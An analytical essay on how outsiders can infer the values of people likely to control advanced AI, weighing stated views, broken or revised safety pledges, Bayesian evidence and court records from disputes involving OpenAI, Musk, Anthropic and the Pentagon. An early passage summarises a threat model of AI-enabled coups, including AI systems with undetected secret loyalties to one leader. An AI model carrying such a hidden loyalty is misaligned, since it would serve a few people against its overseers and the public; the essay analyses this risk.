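# How to estimate the actual values of the people likely to control advanced AI

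## Who may control advanced AI, and what it means to estimate their values

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do most skilled work would give great power to the people who direct them. A controller is a person who can decide, alone or in a small group, what a very capable AI system does and for whom. A controller's values are the things that person wants as ends in themselves, and how they would trade one against another. Nobody can measure these values directly, so outsiders have to infer them from speeches, leaked or subpoenaed messages, business decisions, company charters, surveys of similar people, laboratory experiments and biographies, each of which can mislead in its own way. Estimating these values has become a practical problem because a few companies train the strongest systems, and the US and Chinese governments are still deciding how much authority to claim over them.

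### The likely controllers

The obvious candidates run the leading laboratories: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Elon Musk, whose companies include a rival laboratory, and the heads of Google and Meta. They could come to direct very capable AI by keeping their jobs while their systems improve. People could also use AI to seize power, and *AI-enabled coups*, from the research group Forethought, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to do so. An ordinary coup needs soldiers and clerks to cooperate. Forethought worries that AI workers loyal to one leader could replace them, that an AI system could have a secret loyalty nobody detects, and that a few people could have sole access to the capabilities a coup requires.

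Major investors are candidates because laboratories need their money for chips and data centers, and because a board can replace a chief executive. Microsoft and Masayoshi Son's SoftBank have backed OpenAI, and Amazon has backed Anthropic. How much influence investors have depends on who holds which votes, and that varies a good deal between companies. Boards do use their power, though they do not always keep to their decisions. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, voted unanimously to fire its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ruled out his return. Eleven days later it voted unanimously to take him back. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the board cited input from senior levels of the US government, and that President Donald Trump said afterwards that he had felt strongly about Huang's return.

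The president and his security officials could come to direct private AI systems by asking companies to cooperate, paying them or compelling them. So far they have mostly asked. In June 2026 Trump signed an order requesting early access to new models for a voluntary review of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In October he put four officials in charge of a task force he calls the Super Intelligence Force: the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the trade regulator Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and the personnel director Scott Kupor. The task force has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super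 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The US government could also buy control. It now owns stakes in 40 companies, which Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes as bids for control rather than rescues. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of compulsion in February 2026, when he told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply goods it considers essential to national defense.

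In China, President Xi Jinping and the officials under him could come to direct the strongest systems by deciding what Chinese companies may build, sell and export. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Founders of Chinese laboratories belong on the list for the same reason as their American counterparts, and it is just as unclear how long a government would leave them in charge.

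Any such list goes out of date quickly. Whoever wins the American presidency in 2028 should probably be on it already.

### Values, beliefs, competence and giving up power

Suppose a chief executive releases a model that critics consider dangerous. The executive may care more about money than about other people's safety, which would be a fact about values. The executive may also have wrongly believed that the model was safe. Or that belief may have been reasonable but the company botched the testing, which is a failure of competence. Finally, the executive may have seen the danger and cared about it, but still refused to let a rival get ahead. This last explanation concerns the willingness to give up power for the sake of other goals. It is distinct from values because most people who want power want it as a means, and a person with generous aims can be as unwilling to give it up as anyone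 else.

These four things call for different forecasts. Evidence may correct a false belief, and better staff or a better AI adviser may make up for incompetence, but none of these will sway a leader who does not care about the people at risk.

Real cases mix factual beliefs with values. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what each side said. The emails from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rested largely on factual beliefs that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.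 Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, with an agreement worth up to $200 million at stake, which is evidence of how much he was willing to give up. If his objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability, it would lapse once a model could fight reliably, but it would stand if it was mainly about values. The emails are compatible with both.

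Hegseth's side also combined a view about who ought to decide, that no supplier should hold a veto over the military, with a factual belief, that a restricted model might fail in the middle of an operation. In August 2026 the district court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, and it ruled for the company on most claims. It noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. A month later, in a different Anthropic lawsuit, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The two courts had briefs and an official record and still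 disagreed about the motives behind one department's conduct, so outsiders who have only press coverage should be modest about their own conclusions.

### Why willingness to give up power may matter first

There is a good case that, while the race between laboratories lasts, a leader's willingness to sacrifice other things for power matters more than their final aims. Someone who wants to cure every disease and someone who wants to found a dynasty have much the same next step: get more chips, more money, more talented staff, and a lead over everyone else. Their aims lead them to act differently only when one of them has won and no longer has to compete. Until then, a leader can nearly always gain some expected power by giving up something else, such as another month of safety testing, a rule that limits the leader's own power, or a promise to share the benefits. These sacrifices gain more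 power late in the race, when a small lead may decide the outcome. How often a leader refuses to make them predicts the leader's conduct in this period.

Much good behavior is therefore weak evidence of a leader's values. Plenty of safety research doesn't reduce a company's power, and some of it improves the product. A leader can fund that work generously and sincerely without ever having to choose between safety and power. Outsiders learn much only when the two conflict. Even then the leader's judgment matters, because a leader who reasons toward convenient conclusions will seldom notice the conflict.

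This account of the race seems right, but it is less convincing as a reason to postpone the question of final values. If the race ends with someone whom nobody can remove, it will be too late to ask what that person wants. And if turning down power is a disadvantage in the race, leaders who do so will tend to fall behind, and the eventual winner will probably be less willing to give up power than the average leader today.

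Giving up power is not always a virtue either, because it depends on who takes over. A chief executive who sincerely thinks a rival is reckless has a decent reason to stay ahead. But an ambitious executive has a strong motive to believe the same thing, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

### What people say, what they choose and what they would think later

Stated values are the values a person professes. They are easy to collect but often reveal little about how leaders differ. In November 2026, Altman, Amodei and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, all took the position that humans should keep authority over society's future, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future*. They disagreed about whether people could surrender that authority or lose the ability to exercise it, which an observer could not have learned from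 their shared position.

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what someone chose when other options were open. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China would help other countries develop AI and would promote Chinese open-source models. Tan (2026) noted in *China wants the world to use its AI* that regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models at the time. The export proposals came three months later. They can be consistent with the speech, because a government can share a great deal and still hold back its best technology, and AsiaOne noted that the proposals exempt foreigners who use a model remotely through a programming interface. The proposals do reveal that the government puts security ahead of sharing for those technologies when the two conflict, but this is only indirect evidence of Xi's own preferences.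 Trump's June order is also indirect evidence of his, since the shorter review might reflect his own preference, the industry's lobbying, or both.

Choices also depend on beliefs. A driver taking the wrong exit isn't evidence that they wanted to go where it leads. To infer a value from a decision, an observer needs some idea of what the person thought would happen and what else they could have done.

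Reflective values are the values a person would hold after more information and thought. They matter more here than in ordinary politics because a controller with a very capable AI adviser could have as much of both as they wanted. But the controller might not ask for either, and great power might change them first. Nobody can observe reflective values, and the closest thing to evidence is a person's record of changing their mind when doing so was inconvenient.

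### Estimates as probabilities

Because the evidence is this indirect, a sensible estimate assigns probabilities to several possibilities. For an imaginary leader, an observer might estimate a 55% chance that they would share control once it seemed safe, a 35% chance that they would keep it and govern tolerably, and a 10% chance that they would use it to crush opponents. Summarizing this as "basically decent" would leave out the 10% chance, which may matter more than the rest. These probabilities express the observer's uncertainty, not a verdict on the leader's character.

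The starting point is a base rate: how common a trait is in the group a person belongs to, before anything else is known of them. Each new piece of evidence then moves the estimate by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule, due to Thomas Bayes, is short when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

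In an invented example, 50 of 100 leaders are sincere, meaning they really would give up a large advantage to spare others serious harm. Of these sincere leaders, 45 (90%) pledge to put safety first, and so do 40 (80%) of the 50 insincere ones. Since 45 of the 85 leaders who pledged are sincere, learning that a leader pledged raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to only 53%. The change is small because sincere leaders are only about 1.1 times as likely to pledge as insincere ones, a likelihood ratio of 90/80.

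A sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity. Suppose that of 100 leaders, 50 are sincere and 50 are not, and that 40% of the sincere leaders would turn down a lucrative deal on safety grounds, while 10% of the insincere ones would turn it down for some other reason. Then 20 sincere leaders and 5 insincere ones turn it down, so a leader who does so has an 80% probability of being sincere. The likelihood ratio is 4, since sincere leaders are four times as likely as insincere ones to turn down the deal.

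The one-page safety accord that Trump and AI leaders signed in September 2026 comes close to cheap talk, a statement that a speaker can make without consequence whether or not it is true. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Stan reported that it carries no penalties and no timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk all signed. They may mean every word, but they would probably have signed even if they didn't.

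Refusing a pledge can be stronger evidence than signing it. In the invented example, 5 sincere leaders and 10 insincere ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the estimated probability that a leader is sincere from 50% to 33%. That figure does not apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the signing and declined, because a company may have many reasons to refuse, including legal caution.

The sacrifice is a costly signal, an act that is harder for people who lack the trait it suggests. Even a gift of a billion dollars is a poor signal of generosity if a selfish billionaire would miss the money no more than a generous one.

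It is easy to forget the base rate in this arithmetic. If only 10 of the 100 leaders were sincere, 4 sincere leaders and 9 insincere ones would make the same sacrifice, so the chance that a leader who made it was sincere would be 31%, not 80%. It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. Treating ten pledges as independent evidence would raise a 50% estimate to about 76%, but a person who made the first pledge insincerely could easily make the other nine the same way.

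The third mistake is to ignore selection effects, the distortions that arise when something related to the question affects which cases an observer sees. Suppose the leader had ten separate chances to make a sacrifice like the one above, and the company's press office announces only the sacrifices the leader makes. Nearly all sincere leaders (99%) will make at least one, but so will 65% of insincere leaders, who have a one-in-ten chance of making each sacrifice. If the observer learns only that the leader has made such a sacrifice, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.5, and the estimate from 80% to 60%. To do better, the observer would have to know how many chances the leader passed up, and companies have little reason to publish that number.

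## Public statements and kept or broken promises

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of what the people likely to control advanced AI want, but also the evidence those people have the most freedom to shape. An observer has to establish what a person said before asking whether it was sincere. Press coverage can make that surprisingly hard, as a dispute in November 2026 showed.

### How paraphrase changes a stated value

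On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to sources, people inside Anthropic commonly believe humanity should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The headline called this "surrendering human free will". Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he believed in surrendering free will.

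A person can give up some decision-making power without losing their free will, as a patient does when they let a machine set a drug dose. Amodei could therefore reject the headline without contradicting the view the story described.

The earlier remarks that Mills collected are also of different kinds. In February 2026 Amodei expressed a preference when he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month he made a conditional judgment that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give humans orders. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Mills's summary has Amodei saying that AI "should oversee research", which turns the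 prediction into a recommendation.

Mills also quoted him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even though people might make worse decisions than the AI would. That is probably the most useful of these remarks, because he names something he would give up to keep people in control.

In his reply, Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but said his view of automating particular tasks was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He called more autonomy for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this sort (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The distinction leaves out many cases between a task and a government, such as AI that sets interest rates or decides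 who gets a liver transplant. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's rivals have made similar statements. Wang wrote that people should not accept a "'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. None of these remarks rules out automating tasks, and all three companies sell products that do so. Amodei, paraphrasing unnamed rivals unflatteringly, accused them of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

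Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The colleagues' statements are weaker evidence, since a chief executive can employ people who disagree with him. Amodei has also claimed that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody voted to build machines that replace people. Amodei seems to mean that democracy should govern how AI is used, while Lovely seems to think it should also have decided whether to build it. A record that Amodei "supports democratic control of AI" would miss this difference.

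### Reading many statements at once

Picking a few quotations invites bias, so some researchers have analyzed leaders' statements using a fixed procedure. In *A class for itself*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached all 100 people on Forbes magazine's 2017 list of the richest in technology but got only one face-to-face interview. So they instead compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified English-language Twitter accounts with the same number from a random sample of American users. They also analyzed mission statements from 60 charitable foundations and 17 letters from signers of the Giving Pledge, who promise to give away at least half their wealth.

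The rich used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, compared with 2,267 for the ordinary users. Brockmann and colleagues concluded that the tech elite has a distinctly meritocratic view of the world. They also found that its members often promise to make the world a better place, but no more often than other very wealthy people do.

These counts ignore context, and the word lists are broad. The merit list includes "great", one of the two words the rich tweeted most, so "great to be in Austin" counts as a remark about merit. A second, standard word list for achievement gave a similar gap, which makes the merit result somewhat more credible. The democracy list includes "popular" and words beginning with "conferenc", so a tweet announcing a sales conference counts as a mention of democracy.

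The study's claim that the elite has a contradictory relationship with democracy is weaker still. In the elite's tweets, words about power were slightly associated with words about money and with words about democracy, but words about money and democracy were hardly associated with each other. The researchers called this logically inconsistent, but two things can each be associated with a third without being associated with each other, as rain and sprinklers can both be with wet grass.

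They also could not rule out that hired writers ran the accounts. They argued that other rich people can afford writers too and still sound different, and that a hired writer presumably expresses the client's views. But the difference could equally come from what publicists in each industry think will be well received.

Essays give more context than tweets. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyzes 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Pérez-Urbina uses "doctrine" to mean excessive trust in technology's ability to solve social problems. He labeled sentences as for or against it, gave each label a weight of one or two, and subtracted one total from the other, adjusting for length.

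The leaders varied widely. Andreessen's essays were extremely optimistic, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most critical of the 14 texts. Five of the seven leaders became more favorable to the doctrine over time. In 13 of the texts, the writer acknowledged some risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favored technology. In the other, a manifesto, Andreessen acknowledged no risks.

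Pérez-Urbina chose this frame in advance, and it affects the scores. Admitting a risk counts one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical remedy counts two points for it. A writer who says that AI might escape human control and that researchers should therefore learn to inspect its reasoning is scored as a believer in technological supremacy, though they may only be describing safety research. Pérez-Urbina published his coding rules and cautioned that the scores do not measure anyone's beliefs objectively. With two texts per person, a trend is only a difference between two documents. Altman went from moderately to extremely favorable between July and September 2024, but his audience also changed, from newspaper readers to visitors to his own website, and that seems a likelier explanation than a change of values. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, are missing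 because neither had published a text that met the criteria.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of AI leaders with the public's. The researchers extracted hopes and fears from Time magazine's interviews with its 100 most influential people in AI, then showed 330 American adults pairs of them and asked which one in each pair should get money. Influencers over 38 and billionaires matched the public's priorities worst, while younger influencers and academics matched them best. The public ranked keeping AI from centralizing power in a few hands ninth out of 40 items, and the fear that strict regulation would slow AI down last.

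The comparison is uneven because the public answered questions directly, whereas the influencers' views came from edited interviews that the researchers reworded into a common format. Participants also had to read at least five influencers' views for their answers to count. Only 31 of the 100 influencers worked in industry, so the list is weak evidence about the people likely to control advanced AI in particular. According to the abstract, influencers emphasize regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but the data don't test anyone's motives.

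All three studies describe what leaders talk about. None shows what a leader would give up for it.

### When cheap talk is informative

A statement can be informative even when lying carries no penalty. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out when this happens in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one person knows something and sends a message to another, who acts on it. How much the listener can learn depends on how closely the two agree about what should be done.

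Suppose that a laboratory's leader knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that a regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The leader would like them 10 points looser. The regulator cannot believe precise reports, because the leader would shade every number downward. But the regulator can believe the leader who says only "dangerous" when the level is above 70 and "fairly safe" when it is below. The regulator then sets a strictness of 85 or 35, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 70, the leader wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. The leader therefore prefers 85 when the danger is higher and 35 when it is lower, and has no reason to send the wrong message. If the leader wanted rules more than 25 points looser, the regulator could learn nothing from any message.

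The direction of the disagreement matters as much as its size. If the leader wants rules 10 points stricter than the regulator does, perhaps because strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more, the line falls at 30 instead of 70. The leader will then call all but the safest models dangerous, so the regulator learns much less from the same warning.

Statements are also more credible when a lie could be caught, although a lie that brings a penalty is no longer strictly cheap talk. "We care about humanity" is impossible to check, but "We used a fifth of our computing power for safety" is checkable in principle, and a false statement in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits. Repetition helps by giving a speaker a reputation to protect, but only up to a point. In a later model, *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel showed that someone with hostile aims may tell the truth for a long time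 to earn trust and then lie once the stakes are high enough. Honesty about small things is therefore poor evidence of how a person would behave if they could take control of a government.

### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

Several AI leaders say their own technology could kill vast numbers of people. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. Other critics say the warnings advertise a product's power or distract from harms AI already causes.

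This view has some merit. A company that persuades investors that its product might end the world also persuades them that the product is powerful. The warnings often come with a remedy that the speaker's own company is well placed to supply, which fits the pattern Pérez-Urbina found. The speakers usually don't say that their company should close. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and also warned against "doomerism", which he defined partly as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, and this position is commercial as well as moral.

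The warnings about AI's dangers could be mistaken, but marketing is a poor explanation of where they came from. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This was ten months before OpenAI's launch, when he had no AI model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

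If fear sells AI, leaders should have sounded more alarmed as the market grew after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Most of the seven leaders in Pérez-Urbina's study instead became more optimistic. This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because his scores are a rough proxy for alarm and the sample is tiny. More recently, talk of powerful AI has been politically damaging. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of turning decisions over to AI is feeding a public backlash.

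Some proposals are hard to explain as advertising because they would let outsiders see things that could embarrass the company, a risk that publishing an essay does not carry. In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading laboratories to give outside evaluators offices, badges and "ongoing, employee-like access", and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. Huamani also reported that other technology leaders bristled at the idea that companies could not ensure safety on their own.

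A person can believe a warning and also notice that it raises money. Marketing probably explains which warnings executives repeat, and which remedies they propose, better than it explains why they began to worry. An executive's decision about whether to sign someone else's warning is similarly ambiguous. Of the 19 executives and investors whom Pérez-Urbina identified as the AI elite, only Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest systems. He had incorporated a rival laboratory that same month. Musk later said that he had expected the letter to be futile but wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. The other 18 may have opposed a pause, or may just have thought the letter was badly drafted.

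### Promises against conduct

A promise is more useful than a statement of concern because observers can check whether it was kept. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and disclosure. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

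The study could count only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, and there are legitimate reasons not to. A low score may therefore reflect a broken promise, secrecy, or a promise too vague for anyone to say what keeping it would involve. The scores also rate companies rather than individuals, and a chief executive may have had little to do with them.

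OpenAI made a more specific pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. By May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and later press reports put the share it received at 1–2%. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying the company was committed to doing it. In August 2024 he described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company".

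The gap could have innocent explanations, but each has a weakness. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. But the total would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold in the ten months the team existed for that fifth to shrink to 1–2% of it. OpenAI might also have planned to provide most of the computing power in later years, though it dissolved the team with more than three of the four years left. Altman's later wording makes the pledge easier to keep, because safety efforts across a company can include the tests and filters it needs anyway to sell its products.

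If the press reports are right, this is fairly strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities when chips were scarce. It is weaker evidence that anyone lied in July 2023, because the company may have meant the pledge and failed to foresee how many chips its customers would need. Even so, if a leader sincerely promises a fifth of a scarce resource and then delivers a twentieth of that, it will be hard to rely on that leader's promises about power.

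### When a changed policy shows insincerity

Companies also change their promises openly. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies but kept its ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work fitted its mission. Anthropic made exceptions to its usage rules for selected government agencies that June. Meta opened its models to American defense agencies in November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and a colleague explained Google's change by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

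Four companies loosened their limits within 13 months. Their leaders probably do not all have the same values, so the most likely cause is something the companies had in common, such as demand from governments or the fear of losing contracts to one another. The changes are therefore weak evidence of how the leaders differ. Anthropic's later refusal to drop its last two restrictions is stronger evidence, because not all of the other companies refused under the same pressure.

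Promises about pausing have weakened as well. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Amodei described this policy in the remarks that Pérez-Urbina scored as the most critical of technology in his collection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop even if competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company promised to publish more about risks instead, and in November 2026 Amodei announced a delay to its next training run. OpenAI had also said in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

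Changed circumstances are a good excuse for breaking a promise only if the promise did not already cover them. Competition is an awkward excuse for abandoning a promise to pause, since rivals were racing in 2023 too and stopping is a much smaller sacrifice if everyone else stops. Anthropic's better argument is that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but Washington turned against regulation. How far this excuses Anthropic depends on how plausible that hope was in 2023. OpenAI at least told the public in advance what would release it from its promise, although a careless rival could meet that condition at any time.

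How a company changes a promise is also evidence. Announcing and explaining the change before it becomes profitable suggests more good faith than leaving journalists to discover it. All of a company's revisions should also be considered together. If new information were driving them, some should tighten the rules even when that hurts the company's interests. If nearly all of them loosen the rules just as the rules start to conflict with those interests, the promises were probably unreliable from the start, even if their authors were sincere.

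Google's pledge on weapons shows how hard it is to tell whether a promise reflects leaders' values or the pressure on them. Google made the pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract, so it may reflect the staff's bargaining power more than what the leaders wanted. By 2025 the pressure came from elsewhere, and Google changed the policy in response. Someone with far more power than today's executives would have less to fear from employees, customers or courts, and would stop keeping any promise they had kept only because of those pressures. Public records rarely reveal which promises those are, because they seldom include what executives told one another when they made them.

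## Private messages, internal memos and testimony

Private messages, memos and testimony can fill some of that gap. When Jan Leike complained that his safety team at OpenAI was not getting the computing power it had been promised, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker in April 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their investigation at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

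People choose their public words for listeners who may object to what they want, but they have to be more specific with business partners. A founder can tell the world that AI should benefit everyone, but if he wants to run the company, he has to tell his co-founders how many board seats he expects. People also write messages and diaries before they know how things will turn out, so they can't tailor them to the outcome. Testimony comes later, but lying under oath is a crime, and the witness may be cross-examined by a lawyer who has read the emails.

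Private statements usually have an audience too. A founder writing to a donor wants money, and an executive writing a memo to get a colleague fired will leave out what the colleague did well. A diary can make a passing mood look like a decision. Witnesses against a former boss may now compete with him or resent how he treated them. Outsiders see only what someone leaked or a court made public, often because a litigant thought it would help their case.

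### What the Musk trial decided

Most of the record concerns OpenAI, and much of it became public because Elon Musk sued the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of stealing a charity by turning it into a business, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of both men and a reversal of the company's conversion to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The defendants denied the allegations and said Musk was trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

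The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

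Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the questions about time limits first, and the jurors answered only those, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it, or whether the two had enriched themselves unjustly. The judge had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" in an earlier order, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

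The verdict counts somewhat against Musk's account of being deceived, but it isn't evidence about whether Altman is honest. According to The Ringer, Musk testified that his realization of what was happening came in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The jury still thought he should have sued sooner.

### How each side chose its exhibits

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", he added. A b-corp is a for-profit company with a public purpose. In a filing, Musk's lawyers presented these words as Brockman worrying about how to conceal a plan.

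OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of Brockman's journal entry and gave a different reading. The company said Musk was pressing the two men to commit to the nonprofit, and they declined because it would be deceptive to agree and then change course. Before Brockman testified, The Next Web reported that the journal called the nonprofit mission "a lie". If that report was based on the same line, it misrepresented Brockman's warning to himself as an admission that he had lied.

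The longer text is also unflattering to OpenAI. Brockman wrote of Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk to complain, "correctly", that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI maintains that nobody lied to Musk and that he and his staff knew what Brockman preferred.

Musk and OpenAI both quoted selectively. According to Musk's filing, he insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor, but in the notes of the call, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into something both essentially philanthropic and a company. OpenAI's timeline, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), quoted his demand that he "unequivocally have initial control of the company". His email, which OpenAI printed below the quotation, continues "but this will change quickly". OpenAI also attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy in the second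 sentence of a web page about him for people who want to examine the facts "for themselves".

The judge also filtered the evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) addressed both sides' requests about what the jury could hear. Two days before the trial, after Brockman suggested dropping the claims against individuals, Musk replied by text that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The judge kept the text from the jury because it was part of a settlement discussion, but it suggests that embarrassing the two men was one of Musk's aims.

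### The wish for control

The 2017 emails are unusually useful because the founders were arguing about who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any mental task. They had concluded that they needed investors because computing power would cost billions of dollars.

Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, wrote in a message that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the new company. Musk's own email proposed a board that he would initially control. He would appoint four directors, giving him a quarter of the votes once the board grew to sixteen, and he called that his minimum. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had chosen for the board was against them.

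A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they did not believe he would let his control shrink. They wrote that the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you", and that he might keep it as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended now. Musk broke off the talks that day and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman testified that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk argued that his stake should reflect his role as the largest backer.

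Musk put in writing that he wanted control at the start, so that claim is well supported. The claim that he meant to keep it rests on his co-founders' inferences. A more alarming story comes only from his opponents. Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children. OpenAI repeats the story in its 2026 post. The story may well be true, but Musk's answer was offhand, so it is poor evidence that he planned to do this.

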